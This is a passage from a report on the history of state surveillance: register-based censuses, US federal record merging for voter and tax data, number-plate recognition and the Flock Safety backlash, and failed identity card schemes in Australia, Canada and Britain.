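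A Dutch central register and personal number were proposed by 1970 and blocked. In 1994 municipalities linked their automated population registers in a common system, without the single central file of the earlier plan. The personal number returned in 2007, when the government turned the tax and social security number into a general citizen service number. The Netherlands held a questionnaire census in 1971 but ended the practice when the 1981 count fell through. In 2001, 20 years after Denmark's register-based count, statisticians compiled a "virtual census" from registers and existing sample surveys, and they have repeated it each decade since.

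### The German judgment

West Germany's parliament approved a census law in March 1982 with almost no public attention. Early the next year a boycott movement emerged, seemingly without warning. A survey for the interior ministry that autumn found that 45 per cent of people disagreed with the statement that everyone should complete the form. Opposition was strongest among the Greens, but Frohman reports that 30.7 per cent of the governing conservatives' supporters also disagreed.

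The form itself mattered less than officials' plan to use the answers to correct the local population registers. In the early 1970s the government had wanted to computerise those registers around a national identification number, and the police and intelligence agencies hoped to add machine-readable identity cards. A parliamentary committee rejected the number in 1976 on constitutional grounds. Protesters suspected that the census was a way of getting the same system without the number.

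Liberals and conservatives challenged the census in court rather than protesting in the streets. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the count two weeks before census day in April 1983 and ruled in December. The judges based their decision on the constitution's protection of human dignity and the free development of the personality. They argued that people who can't tell what others know about them may stop exercising their rights, for instance by staying away from a demonstration. Computers can also combine harmless items of data into a profile, so no item is trivial once a machine can process it. The court concluded that people must, in principle, be able to decide who may use their data, a right it called informational self-determination. The state may override this right only for a compelling public interest, under a clear and proportionate law that ties the data to a stated purpose.

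The court accepted most of the census questions because a modern state needs statistics. It struck down the provisions for passing individual answers to local registers and other authorities, since nobody could know how they would be used. It also rejected the suggestion of taking the data from existing files instead. Joining those files would require something like a common personal number, which the judges called a decisive step towards registering and cataloguing the whole person.

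Parliament passed a new law, and the government held the count in May 1987 without the register corrections. A second boycott won less support and lasted a year. Frohman concludes that the authorities failed to provide all the privacy protection they had promised, but the court's judgment had left protesters with little legal ground for objecting.

Historians disagree about why Germans resisted. Götz Aly and Karl-Heinz Roth, in a book written during the first boycott, stressed the role of censuses and registers in Nazi persecution. Frohman argues that this memory mattered less than new computers and databases, which made the old fears plausible. If Frohman is right, the German case is a better guide to other countries, since all of them bought computers but only some share that memory. The 1966 outcry in the United States, which had never been occupied, supports Frohman.

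Germany has since done much of what the court warned against. For the 2011 census, statisticians took most of the population data from municipal registers and employment files, sent questionnaires to about one household in ten to correct errors, and asked property owners about buildings. With no common number, they had to match people by name, birth date and address. The Constitutional Court upheld the method in 2018. In 2021 parliament passed a law making the tax identification number a common key for some fifty government registers, largely reviving the personal number blocked in 1976, though the registers are still being connected. The German census with register correction was mandated in 1982, blocked in 1983 and replaced by a modified count in 1987. The register-based census was feasible from 1981 but did not come into operation until 30 years later.

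### Registers replace the questionnaire

Many other governments did the same as the Dutch and German ones. *The Evolving Census Landscape* (Tadesse, 2025) reports what countries told the UN's statistics division about their census methods. Each round covers ten years, and the figures for the 2030 round are plans.

| Census round | Full enumeration | Registers combined with surveys or counts | Fully register-based |
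|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 2020 | 69% | 18% | 12% |
| 2030 (planned) | 54% | 24% | 23% |

The figures come from surveys with 126 responses in 2013 and 155 in 2024, so part of the change may reflect which countries answered. The total also includes autocracies. However, the same change appears in a fixed group of mostly democratic countries, the 27 current members of the European Union. Seventeen of them held a traditional census in 2001 and only six did in 2021, according to *Approach to the manner of taking the next Census*, a decision paper from Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics office.

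Tadesse attributes the shift mainly to high costs, growing non-response and demand for more up-to-date figures. Privacy worries, unexpectedly, also seem to have encouraged it. In the 2020 round, 52 per cent of countries called privacy and confidentiality a moderate or significant difficulty. A government that can't persuade people to fill in a form can instead use records that they have no practical way to stay out of.

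New Zealand decided in 2025 to drop the full census survey, against expert advice. In 2024 its statistics office had asked a ten-member panel to assess five census designs. The panel favoured the general direction but doubted that government records would be good enough by 2028, and recommended one more full survey that year. The available budget was NZ$227 million, compared with NZ$326 million for the previous census, and all five designs exceeded it. The office then drew up two cheaper designs and recommended the one without a full survey.

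In June 2025 New Zealand's statistics minister, Shane Reti, announced that there would be no 2028 census (RNZ, *Five-yearly Census to be scrapped from 2030*, 2025). The new system will rely mainly on tax, health, education and injury-claim records, with annual sample surveys from 2027. Only 88 per cent of people had completed the 2023 form. Researchers who use the census objected that government records describe households and well-being poorly. Linking records is also harder than in Denmark, because New Zealand has no number shared across government, so statisticians mostly match people by name and birth date. The register-based census was proposed in 2024, adopted in 2025 and is due to be fully operating in 2030, which would be a lag of 49 years.

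In the same month, June 2025, the UK Statistics Authority recommended a census questionnaire for England and Wales in 2031, the opposite of New Zealand's choice. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had consulted in 2023 on relying on administrative data alone. Ministers accepted the recommendation in July, and ONS says it was meant to serve people who use the figures. ONS is still developing population estimates from government records, which would make a later switch easier, and a register-based census could be considered again for the census after 2031. Reti thought New Zealand's smaller population made the problem easier. Neither country treated the choice mainly as a question of surveillance.

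### Merging American federal records, 2025–26

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) program dates from 1986, when Congress wanted a way to check the immigration status of people applying for certain benefits. For nearly four decades, officials mainly searched the immigration records of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), one person at a time. In March 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials a way to check voters' citizenship and told the Social Security Administration to open its records for this purpose. DHS then linked the two sets of records, allowed searches by Social Security number and let officials check many people at once.

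In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described how a check of a voter's citizenship works. A state sends names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers to DHS, which passes them to the Social Security Administration. The agency's computers compare each item separately and return a true-or-false result for each, along with indicators of whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. The state sees the outcome and, if citizenship is not confirmed, may have to ask the voter for proof.

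A partial number is a weak key for matching records. If a state has only the last four digits, the 10,000 possibilities combined with some 29,000 birth dates give about 290 million combinations for a population of roughly 340 million. Many people therefore share both with someone else, and the state has to use names to tell them apart.

Matching someone to the correct Social Security record can still give the wrong citizenship status. A person who applied for a Social Security number as a foreigner and later became a citizen may still be recorded as a foreigner, because the agency does not require an update. Social Security officials warned that the citizenship data was accurate for their own programmes but might not be current for other uses. In Texas, officials required proof of citizenship from League of Women Voters members whom federal records had misclassified, and cancelled some of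 their registrations. This is an example of function creep, because data adequate for paying pensions was used to check eligibility to vote.

The League, a voting rights group, sued with others in September 2025. In June 2026 a federal judge set aside the new system, ruling that DHS lacked the legal authority for it and that it violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. On 4 September the appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended the ruling in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority wrote that the lower courts were keeping the government from using the program it thought "best suited to the task", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court revives expansion of federal voter database* (2026). Justice Jackson, dissenting with two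 colleagues, gave more weight to the risk of burdening even a few lawful voters.

The Supreme Court's order lets SAVE run until the appeal ends and, if the losing side asks the justices to review the case, until they have dealt with that too. It did not settle whether the system is legal. The order came too late for mass changes to voter rolls before the November elections, since federal law forbids them in the last weeks before a vote, though states could still look up individuals. Five weeks before the vote, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found no purges large enough to matter.

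A separate presidential order of March 2026 tells DHS to create and distribute "State Citizenship Lists". In an August opinion on whether challenges to the order were premature, the Supreme Court described this instruction as an internal directive from the president to a subordinate. Such lists would come closer to a national population register than anything the United States has had. An executive order mandated the expanded SAVE in March 2025, and the system was operating later that year. A court set it aside in June 2026, the Supreme Court let it resume in September, and the final outcome is undecided.

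The US government has done worse with tax records. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies except under strict conditions. In July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people whom ICE suspected of being in the country unlawfully. The law requires the requesting agency to supply the person's address, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode (Raymond 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). ICE had received 47,289 records, less than 4 per cent of the number it sought, before a judge stopped the practice in November 2025.

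A unanimous D.C. Circuit panel upheld the block on 8 September 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without checking any request individually. The government complained that the ruling hindered law enforcement, and Pillard replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The case probably differs from SAVE because the tax law spells out what an agency must supply before it gets a name or address, and the IRS plainly skipped a step.

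Judges on another appeals court, the First Circuit in Boston, seemed no more receptive in October, repeatedly suggesting that the government's reading of an exception for criminal investigations could expose almost anyone's tax return, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The IRS began sharing taxpayers' addresses with ICE in 2025 under an agreement between the agencies, and a court blocked the sharing that November, before it became routine. The block was still in force after the September 2026 ruling.

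## Number-plate recognition, 1976–2026

Number-plate readers can record where motorists go without their cooperation, because cars already display their registration numbers and governments already know who keeps each car. Britain built a national network of these cameras without a specific law for it. Germany's Constitutional Court let police check plates but not store them all. In the United States, thousands of police agencies bought readers, and in 2026 more than 200 towns, cities and counties gave them up.

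### How a plate reader works

A camera photographs each passing vehicle, usually with an infrared flash, because plates reflect infrared light strongly and stand out from the bodywork even at night. Software finds the plate, separates the characters and identifies each one. It then checks the result against valid plate formats, which helps distinguish a letter O from a zero. The system outputs the plate number as text with the time and place, and newer systems add the vehicle's make, model and colour.

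Software that reads each character correctly 99 per cent of the time gets a seven-character plate right about 93 per cent of the time (0.99⁷). At 95 per cent per character, the figure falls to about 70 per cent. Early plate readers got between 70 and 90 per cent of plates right in roadside trials, according to a history by the retired engineer Geoffrey Hill in Traffic Technology Today.

Police can compare each plate with a list of wanted vehicles, such as stolen cars, and discard any that doesn't match within a second or so, or they can store every sighting. Stored sightings let them look up where a car was last month, which cars passed near two different burglaries, or which car keeps appearing behind another. Apart from errors, checking a list mainly affects the people on it, while storage creates a history of movements for everyone, including people nobody suspected at the time. Most of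 the legal and political disputes have been about storage.

### Britain's network

The Home Office's Police Scientific Development Branch invented the plate reader in 1976. It had working prototypes by 1979 and tried them at the Dartford Tunnel, east of London, to find real stolen cars, so the technology became feasible that year. The first arrest came in 1981.

For the next decade the readers' main commercial use was counting traffic. In 1993, at roadworks on the M20 motorway, engineers used two cameras to time each car over a known distance, and a sign displayed the plate and speed of any car exceeding the 50 mph limit. Hill reports that after two weeks the share of drivers breaking the limit had fallen from 36.3 to 17 per cent, even though police could not use this evidence to prosecute anyone.

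Terrorism gave the police a stronger reason to want plate readers. In July 1993, after an IRA bomb wrecked part of the City of London, police put a cordon of checkpoints and cameras around the financial district. By 1997 plate readers were checking the cars that entered it. From 2002 the Home Office ran pilots called Project Laser, first with nine police forces and from 2003 with 23. Teams of officers waited near a reader and stopped the cars it flagged. According to the official evaluation, each of these officers made about 100 arrests a year, about ten times the average. That comparison makes the cameras look more effective than they were, because the teams did little except stop cars that a computer had already picked out. Ministers nonetheless backed a national network.

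A national data centre opened in Hendon, north London, in 2006 and stored sightings from police forces across the country. In 2019 a single national system began to replace it and the forces' separate databases. The network took in 25 to 35 million sightings a day in 2016, and about 60 million a day from some 12,700 cameras according to a later Home Office assessment summarised by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Each sighting is kept for a year, which amounts to about 22 billion records at any time. The Department for Work and Pensions and the medicines regulator can use the system, as well as the police.

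Parliament never passed a law specifically authorising police number-plate recognition, and police rely on their general powers and data protection law. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires them to have regard to a code of practice for surveillance cameras, including plate readers, but sets no limit on how many cameras they install. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversaw the code, questioned the legal framework and referred the matter to the Home Office, according to *Police use of automatic number plate recognition* (2016). The commissioner also agreed with the police that the cameras' locations should stay secret.

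Objectors won only local disputes, which did not affect the national system. In 2010 police in Birmingham abandoned a scheme of about 200 cameras, many of them plate readers, in mainly Muslim neighbourhoods after residents learned that counter-terrorism money had paid for it. In 2013 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found that police had acted unlawfully by surrounding the small town of Royston with plate readers that logged every car going in or out. Plate recognition was feasible in Britain in 1979 and came into national operation in 2006, a lag of 27 years. It never had a specific mandate and was still in use in 2026.

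### Germany's two rulings

Several German states wrote plate checks into their police laws, which opponents could then challenge in court. On 11 March 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provisions in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein for violating the right to informational self-determination, which it had recognised in the census case. The judges said that a check does not interfere with a driver's rights if the computer compares the plate at once and deletes it without trace when nothing matches. But neither law clearly defined what police could look for, when they could do so, or how they could use the results, so police could have used the readers to trace people's movements.

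On 18 December 2018, ruling on laws in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Hesse, the court went further and held that even an instant check interferes with the rights of every driver who passes, whether or not the plate matches, because the state deliberately examines all of them. Police therefore need a sufficient reason for each operation, such as protecting life or other interests of considerable weight. The court struck down provisions that allowed checks for lesser purposes, and others meant to guard the border, which is a federal responsibility.

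The Bavarian figures help explain why the judges cared about drivers whose plates matched nothing on the list. The state's readers scanned about eight million plates a month and raised some 40,000 to 50,000 alerts. Officers compared the pictures with the list and found that only about 500 to 600 of those alerts, roughly 1 in 100, were correct. Most of the rest were misreadings.

German police may still set up readers at particular places for a limited time, compare plates with a list chosen for the purpose, and act on matches that an officer has confirmed. They must delete all other data immediately. Since 2021 a national law has also let investigators search for the cars of suspects in serious crimes, but only temporarily and not across the whole road network.

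Plate checks were feasible in 1979 and in operation in some German states by 2007. The Federal Constitutional Court restricted them in 2008, states revived them in narrower form, and the court restricted them again in 2018. Despite these limits, police in Brandenburg, the state around Berlin, stored every plate on some motorways for years and stopped only in 2021. A regional court ruled the practice unlawful the next year. Germany has never mandated general storage of plate data.

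### American police and Flock Safety

American police agencies bought readers individually, usually as ordinary equipment. The Justice Department's periodic surveys show that use among large agencies rose from a minority in 2007 to almost all by 2020, though the published shares cover different groups of agencies. In 2007 about 19 per cent of agencies with at least 100 officers had readers. In 2013 the share among all local police departments, about half of which have fewer than ten officers, was 17 per cent. By 2020 every department serving more than a million people used them, as did nearly 90 per cent of sheriffs' offices with 500 or more deputies.

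Flock Safety, founded in 2017 according to Truthout, then made the technology cheap enough for small towns. It began by selling cameras to neighbourhood associations. Its main innovation was storing customers' plate sightings on its own servers, so that police in one town could search cameras in thousands of others. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reported that the company had over 120,000 cameras by August 2026. That was about twice as many per resident as the British police network. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reported that more than 5,000 police agencies used its products. Investors valued the company at $8.4 billion in April 2026.

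Sharing data also exposed each town to decisions made elsewhere. In August 2025 an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by letting federal border officers use Illinois data. The City of Evanston (2025), a suburb of Chicago, switched off all 19 cameras and gave notice to end its contract. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) reports that in one California city a statewide search feature had been active on 29 of 30 cameras without the police knowing. More than 250 agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches. In Texas, sheriff's deputies used the network to look for a woman who had had an abortion.

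Individual officers also misused number-plate readers. One in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, looked up a former partner more than 40 times, and prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, charged another with 100 felonies. The criminologist Ian Adams told Fortune (2026) that police had abused older databases in the same way, which suggests that anyone who had worked in policing could have predicted this misuse.

Flock says its cameras helped in about a million investigations in 2025 and found some 10,000 missing people, though "helped" may cover anything from identifying a suspect to one search among many. Going without plate readers has drawbacks. Austin ended its contract in June 2025, and after a shooting spree in 2026 its Democratic mayor said the readers could have helped police find the suspects sooner.

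### The terminations of 2026

Two groups opposed to warrantless plate tracking count the places that have left. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions as well as ended contracts, and dates each one by the vote or announcement because cameras are often switched off later. According to TechSpot (2026), it had 214 entries going back to 2021 by the end of August 2026. Of these, 165 were from 2026, including 90 from August, four times as many as in July. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, lists contracts that local governments have cancelled or declined to renew since January 2025. Its list excludes pauses and places that changed supplier, and included 284 governments by 22 October.

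| Period | Departures | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 | 49 | Secure Justice |
| January–June 2026 | about 53 | Secure Justice |
| July 2026 | about 22 | Secure Justice |
| August 2026 | 90 | Secure Justice |
| September 2026 | at least 59 | Institute for Justice |
| 1–22 October 2026 | 30 | Institute for Justice |

The apparent fall after August may come partly from the institute's narrower rule and from late additions to its list. The lists also include Newburgh, New York, under both September and October, and count Richmond, Virginia, as an October departure although its contract runs until July 2027. Two of the September entries are places that cancelled before the cameras went up, so they are blocked adoptions rather than reversals.

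Many officials said residents' objections had changed their minds, and the pressure came from both parties. Lago Vista, a Texas town that Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, voted unanimously to leave. Some departures had more to do with money. Richmond's mayor instead said the system had become "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. If others reason the same way, departures will lead to more departures, because much of what each customer pays for is access to other customers' cameras.

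Two Republican-led states restricted plate readers within days of each other. On 28 August Texas governor Greg Abbott barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, just before the Texas Tribune revealed that one agency had put $30 million from a car insurance tax into them. On 31 August Florida's transport department barred plate readers of any make from state highways, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Texas cities can still pay for cameras themselves, and Florida towns can still put them on their own streets. Both measures nevertheless pushed local governments, including Plano in Texas and Panama City in Florida, to leave Flock.

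Local decisions were easier to reverse in the United States than in Britain because American police had bought the system through town contracts. Each contract had an expiry date, the town council could vote on it, and there was a private company to blame. British residents had no comparable contract to cancel. Cancelling did not take a town's drivers out of the network, though, because neighbouring forces could keep their cameras. The town of Newburgh, for example, kept using the system after the city of Newburgh had stopped.

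### Flock's claim of ten to one

A Flock spokesperson said that new city partnerships had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. In August the chief executive, Garrett Langley, put the ratio of new to departing customers at seven to one, according to MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026). The company did not publish the number of new customers behind either ratio.

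Secure Justice's 165 departures would imply about 1,650 new cities in eight months, which is hard to believe of a company that serves about 5,000 communities in total. Flock's claim is more plausible if it counted only contracts that customers let expire. That count would leave out 61 of the table's 89 departures from September and October, which were early terminations. A ratio of contracts also ignores their size, so El Paso's 150 cameras count the same as a village's two.

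Later events suggest that business was worse than the ratio implied. In October Flock cut its staff by 18 per cent through voluntary departures, and on 2 December it announced that it would lay off another 28 per cent (Primack 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). A notice to Georgia officials put the second cut at 391 jobs. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) attributes the cuts to slower growth than expected. Since Flock was still growing, it may well have gained more customers than it lost over the year, though some of the growth came from drones. The 284 agencies that left equal about 6 per cent of the roughly 5,000 that use Flock, so most customers stayed.

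A city that replaces Flock with a rival still uses plate readers. Nobody has published a count of such switches, but NPR has reported two, in the Colorado cities of Denver and Longmont. Denver gave a one-year contract to Axon, best known for Tasers and police body cameras, with new rules on keeping data and sharing it with federal authorities. Axon's chief executive told investors that "a significant number of agencies" wanted to switch, but the company would not say how much business it had gained.

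Other cities considered replacing Flock with another supplier and decided against it. Tempe, Arizona, approved a trial of three Axon readers in March, but in August it switched off its 33 Flock cameras and decided not to hire another company (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). Englewood, Colorado, and Albany, California, also voted down rival systems in September. Because the institute excludes known switches, its 284 entries are mostly places that gave up the readers altogether, at least for now. On the evidence so far, switching suppliers appears to be the exception.

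### State laws, lawsuits and the position in December 2026

State laws have mostly limited plate readers without banning them. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate within three minutes unless it matches a list. Virginia has let police keep plates for 21 days since July 2025. California barred its police from sharing sightings with other states in 2015. Since 2024, Illinois has forbidden using sightings to enforce other states' abortion laws or to pursue people over immigration status, but the Illinois audit shows that such a law can fail for months before anyone notices. In August 2026, Flock cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven in some places. British police can keep sightings for about a year.

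No federal statute governs plate readers. Republicans in Congress filed at least two bills to restrict them in July 2026, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Flock in August.

The Institute for Justice is suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, arguing that police should need a warrant to search stored plate records. It can cite the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, which required a warrant for a week or more of a person's phone location records. Cities reply that plates are in public view and that a camera records a car for only a moment. The case for a warrant depends largely on how dense the cameras are, since a few on main roads reveal little, while hundreds can show where someone sleeps, works and worships. No court has yet settled the question nationwide.

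Cities were still dropping plate recognition in November, when San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its Flock cameras, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). The technology was feasible in 1979, and all the largest American police departments used it routinely by 2020, a lag of at most 41 years. No national law mandated it. By 22 October 2026, at least 284 local governments had blocked or reversed the adoption of plate recognition, but most agencies that used it kept doing so.

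## Identity card plans in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 1985–2011

Opponents have more chances to stop a national identity card than police plate readers, which require nothing of motorists, because a card needs a law, a register and the cooperation of everyone who is meant to carry it. Between 1985 and 2007 ministers in Australia, Canada and Britain proposed four new cards, and none reached general use. The United States avoided a national card, but in 2005 Congress set federal standards for state driving licences, and officials took twenty years to enforce them.

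### The Australia Card

Australia dropped its wartime identity card soon after the war. Three government reports between 1975 and 1981 suggested a national identification scheme to make administration more efficient, but two cabinet ministers thought the idea politically unworkable (Clarke, 1992, *The Resistible Rise of the National Personal Data System*). In March 1985 the head of a taxpayers' association proposed it to the Labor prime minister, Bob Hawke, as a way to catch tax cheats. By July the health minister, Neal Blewett, was promoting an "Australia Card" in the national sporting colours, and *Aust, tax reform essential, says Treasurer* (The Press, 1985) reported that people could receive cards from mid-1986.

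The Australian government wanted the Australia Card to reduce tax evasion, welfare fraud and illegal immigration. Its Health Insurance Commission, which ran the public health scheme Medicare, would keep a central register and give every resident a number, including babies. People would have to show the card to start a job, open a bank account or claim benefits. Employers and banks would report wages and interest to the tax office under the card number, and the office could compare them with tax returns. Caslon Analytics, an Australian research firm, suggests that "Australia Number" would have been a better name.

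About 37 agencies asked to use the Australia Card register, and the bill gave access to five. The commission advised ministers to hold "only less sensitive data" at first and add the rest once the public was readier to accept it, according to Clarke (1987), in *Just Another Piece of Plastic for your Wallet*. Clarke, a computing consultant, opposed the card, but some of the best evidence against it came from government agencies. The commission planned to build the register from its Medicare files, but it had issued Medicare cards for 15.8 million people when the population was 15.2 million. The welfare department testified that most overpayments arose because claimants misunderstood or misstated their circumstances, which an identity card would not correct.

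Early polls put support for the Australia Card at about 70 per cent. In May 1986 a majority of the Joint Select Committee on an Australia Card (1986), including one member from the governing Labor Party, advised against the card and preferred improving the existing tax file number. The government introduced its bill anyway. The Senate, where Labor lacked a majority, rejected it late in 1986 and again in April 1987.

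Under the Australian constitution, a government whose bill the Senate has twice rejected can dissolve both houses and call an election. If the Senate rejects the bill again after the election, the two houses can vote on it together. Hawke called such an election for July 1987. The card was the formal reason, but Clarke attributes the timing to leadership crises in the opposition parties, and Hawke gave the card less than two lines in his policy speech. *The Loose Cannon* (Davies 2004), by a veteran campaigner against identity cards, credits the protest movement with forcing the election, though it also describes a Sydney rally in June 1987 that drew fewer than a hundred people.

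Labor won the election, and its combined majority in the two houses was large enough to pass the bill. On 28 July, seventeen people with very different politics met to plan a last effort against it. They founded the Australian Privacy Foundation and launched it in Sydney with a right-wing broadcaster, a rock singer and the designer of a yacht that had won the America's Cup. Within weeks, 4,000 people filled a hall in the country town of Orange, equal to one in seven residents, and at least 20,000 marched in Perth.

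In late 1986 about 60 per cent of people supported the card and 30 per cent opposed it, but by September 1987 those figures had roughly reversed. The Press' *Beware the State* (1987) likewise put support below 40 per cent and opposition above 50. The campaign group Privacy International later described a larger swing to visiting Canadian MPs, from about 90 per cent in favour to 90 per cent against, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration's *A National Identity Card for Canada?* (2003). The figure of 90 per cent against may come from newspapers' letters pages, since 475 of the 526 letters that The Australian received in early September opposed the card.

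The bill failed because of a drafting flaw. Its main provisions would take effect on a date that ministers had to set by regulation, and either house could veto a regulation. So even if a joint vote passed the bill, the Senate could stop it from taking effect. A retired government lawyer, Ewart Smith, spotted the flaw, and the opposition revealed it in parliament on 23 September. The government could not correct the bill without losing its right to a joint vote, because that right applied only to the bill the Senate had already rejected.

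Six days later Hawke (1987), in *Tax Cheating and Welfare Fraud*, blamed the opposition's "obstructive tactics" and dropped the card. The Australian Senate's *Australia Card Bill 1986 (No. 3)* (1987) records a resolution that gives two reasons, "overwhelming public opposition" and the Senate's readiness to veto the regulations. The flaw probably affected when the government dropped the card more than whether it did. Without public anger, ministers could have introduced a corrected bill, but by then the Labor cabinet in New South Wales opposed the card, the three non-Labor states were refusing to supply birth records, and backbenchers in marginal seats feared losing their jobs.

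Hawke turned immediately to the tax file number. Under laws passed from 1988, employers and later banks deducted tax at the top rate from anyone who did not give them the number. From 1990, officials used it to match tax and welfare records. The government also passed Australia's first national privacy law. An identity card backed by a central computer register was feasible from 1968, when Denmark opened its register. The Australia Card is a blocked case because ministers proposed it in 1985 and abandoned it in 1987 without a mandate. The expanded tax file number replaced part of it from 1988.

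### The Access Card

John Howard led the opposition that defeated the Australia Card. In July 2005, a week after bombers killed 52 people in London, Howard, by then prime minister, said Australia should again debate an identity card, according to a collection of quotations kept by the Australian Privacy Foundation. That December, Australia's main business chamber warned that an identity card system could cost up to A$15 billion.

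In April 2006 the government settled on a narrower plan, a chip card that would replace the Medicare card and up to sixteen others. Its stated aims were to reduce benefit fraud and make services simpler to use. People would need the card only to receive Medicare, welfare or veterans' benefits. In a business case that Hart cites in a law journal, the consultants forecast that 16 million people would register, roughly the whole adult population.

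Chip-based identity cards were feasible by 2001, when Malaysia started issuing them. In Australia, Howard's government proposed the Access Card in April 2006, and three ministers handled it in about a year. In *Does the public support the Government's proposal?*, campaigners at the Australian Privacy Foundation admitted that public opinion was hard to judge because the government had released so little detail. According to Bright Law, a Senate committee objected in early 2007 to considering the card before it had seen a second bill containing the safeguards, and the minister agreed to combine the two bills. Labor won the election that November and cancelled the project late that year, before registration began.

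### Canada's debate without a design

In November 2002, Canada's immigration minister, Denis Coderre, called for a debate on a national identity card, citing identity theft and the previous year's terrorist attacks. He did not say what the card would contain, who would have to carry it or what it would cost. The government had rejected a similar idea in 1999, when it estimated that a smart card to replace the Social Insurance Number would cost C$1.2 billion to C$3.6 billion.

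A poll in December 2002 found 57 per cent in favour of an identity card, but the question followed three others about terrorism. A government survey two months later tested whether the order of questions affected support. About 60 per cent supported a card when asked at the start, and more than 70 per cent did when asked after questions about fraud and biometrics (identification by fingerprints, eyes or other bodily features). This was true for both voluntary and compulsory cards. Fewer than one person in twenty could correctly say what biometrics meant. The pollsters warned that support might have peaked, because lawyers, academics and the press would dominate any debate and nearly all of them would argue against the card.

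Most witnesses before the parliamentary committee opposed a Canadian identity card. They pointed out that American officials had known the names of many of the September 2001 hijackers without knowing what they intended. They also asked what documents people would use to apply, because a costly new card issued on the basis of a forged birth certificate would only make the false identity more convincing. In *Why We Should Resist a National ID Card for Canada*, Marleau (2003), the interim privacy commissioner, stressed the databases that the card would require. Marleau put the cost of setting up the system at C$3 billion to C$5 billion.

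Coderre had little support in government. A cabinet colleague and former immigration minister said the card was "not on the table", in remarks quoted on openparliament.ca. The campaign quickly lost momentum after the committee published its interim report in October 2003, according to *Minister Backpedals on National ID Cards*, a bulletin of the Canadian Association of University Teachers. Coderre moved to another post that December. The Western Standard reports that a later public security minister, Stockwell Day, raised the idea again, and that officials then studied an electronic version but dropped it, partly because identity is largely a provincial matter.

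Canada did issue a new secure card to permanent residents, starting in 2002, and had produced about 600,000 by October 2003. It is arguable whether the card for everyone was ever a government proposal, because the cabinet had not agreed to it. This report counts it because a minister promoted it in office. The general card was feasible by 2001, a minister proposed it in 2002, and the government let it lapse in 2003, which counts as a block.

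### Britain's register

Britain went much further. In July 2002 the Home Secretary, David Blunkett, began a consultation on an "entitlement card" to prevent people from claiming public services under false identities. Officials told the Canadian MPs that support for the card was broad but not deep, and that a "liberal minority" strongly opposed it. They also said the card would be of little use against terrorism, but by 2004 ministers were presenting it partly as a counter-terrorism measure.

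Polls that year put support at about 80 per cent. A first bill ran out of time before the 2005 election, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted down clauses in a second bill that would have forced passport applicants to take a card. Under the compromise that became law on 30 March 2006, applicants would go on the register but could decline the card until 2010.

The scheme centred on the National Identity Register, which the act allowed to hold some fifty kinds of information, including past addresses, ten fingerprints, scans of both irises and a log of when someone had checked the entry. Anyone who refused a government order to register could face a penalty of up to £2,500. To stop people from enrolling twice, a computer would compare each new set of fingerprints with all those already stored. In December 2006 the government decided to reuse existing databases instead of building a single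 new one, and shelved the iris scans.

The consultation paper had estimated that the scheme would cost £1.3 billion to £3.1 billion, depending on the card. By 2005 the Home Office estimated £5.8 billion over ten years, including new passports, while researchers at the London School of Economics estimated £10.6 billion to £19.2 billion. Ministers disputed the higher range and argued that most of the spending would be needed for biometric passports anyway. By the summer of 2005, some polls showed the public almost evenly divided on the scheme. In November 2007, ministers admitted that the tax authorities had lost two discs holding the child benefit records of 25 million people, which made official promises about data security harder to believe.

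The British government planned to issue identity cards to airport workers first, but unions objected, and in June 2009 ministers made the cards voluntary for them. That November, residents of Greater Manchester became the first members of the public able to buy a card, for £30. About 15,000 people obtained one before the general election of May 2010. The Home Office had spent almost £300 million, or roughly £20,000 per card.

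Both parties in Britain's new coalition had promised to scrap the identity card scheme. The Identity Documents Act received royal assent in December 2010, the cards became invalid a month later, and holders got no refund. In February 2011 contractors shredded the register's 500 hard drives.

The coalition kept the biometric cards that Britain had been issuing to foreign residents since November 2008. These cards had begun as part of the same programme, under a separate immigration law, and carried the holder's fingerprints on a chip. They were renamed residence permits and remained in use until online eVisas replaced them at the end of 2024. As with American fingerprinting in 1940, the requirement to hold a card survived for people who could not vote on it. A card with fingerprints on a chip was feasible by 2001. British ministers proposed a national card of this kind in 2002, and Parliament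 mandated it in 2006 and blocked it in 2010.

### REAL ID in the United States

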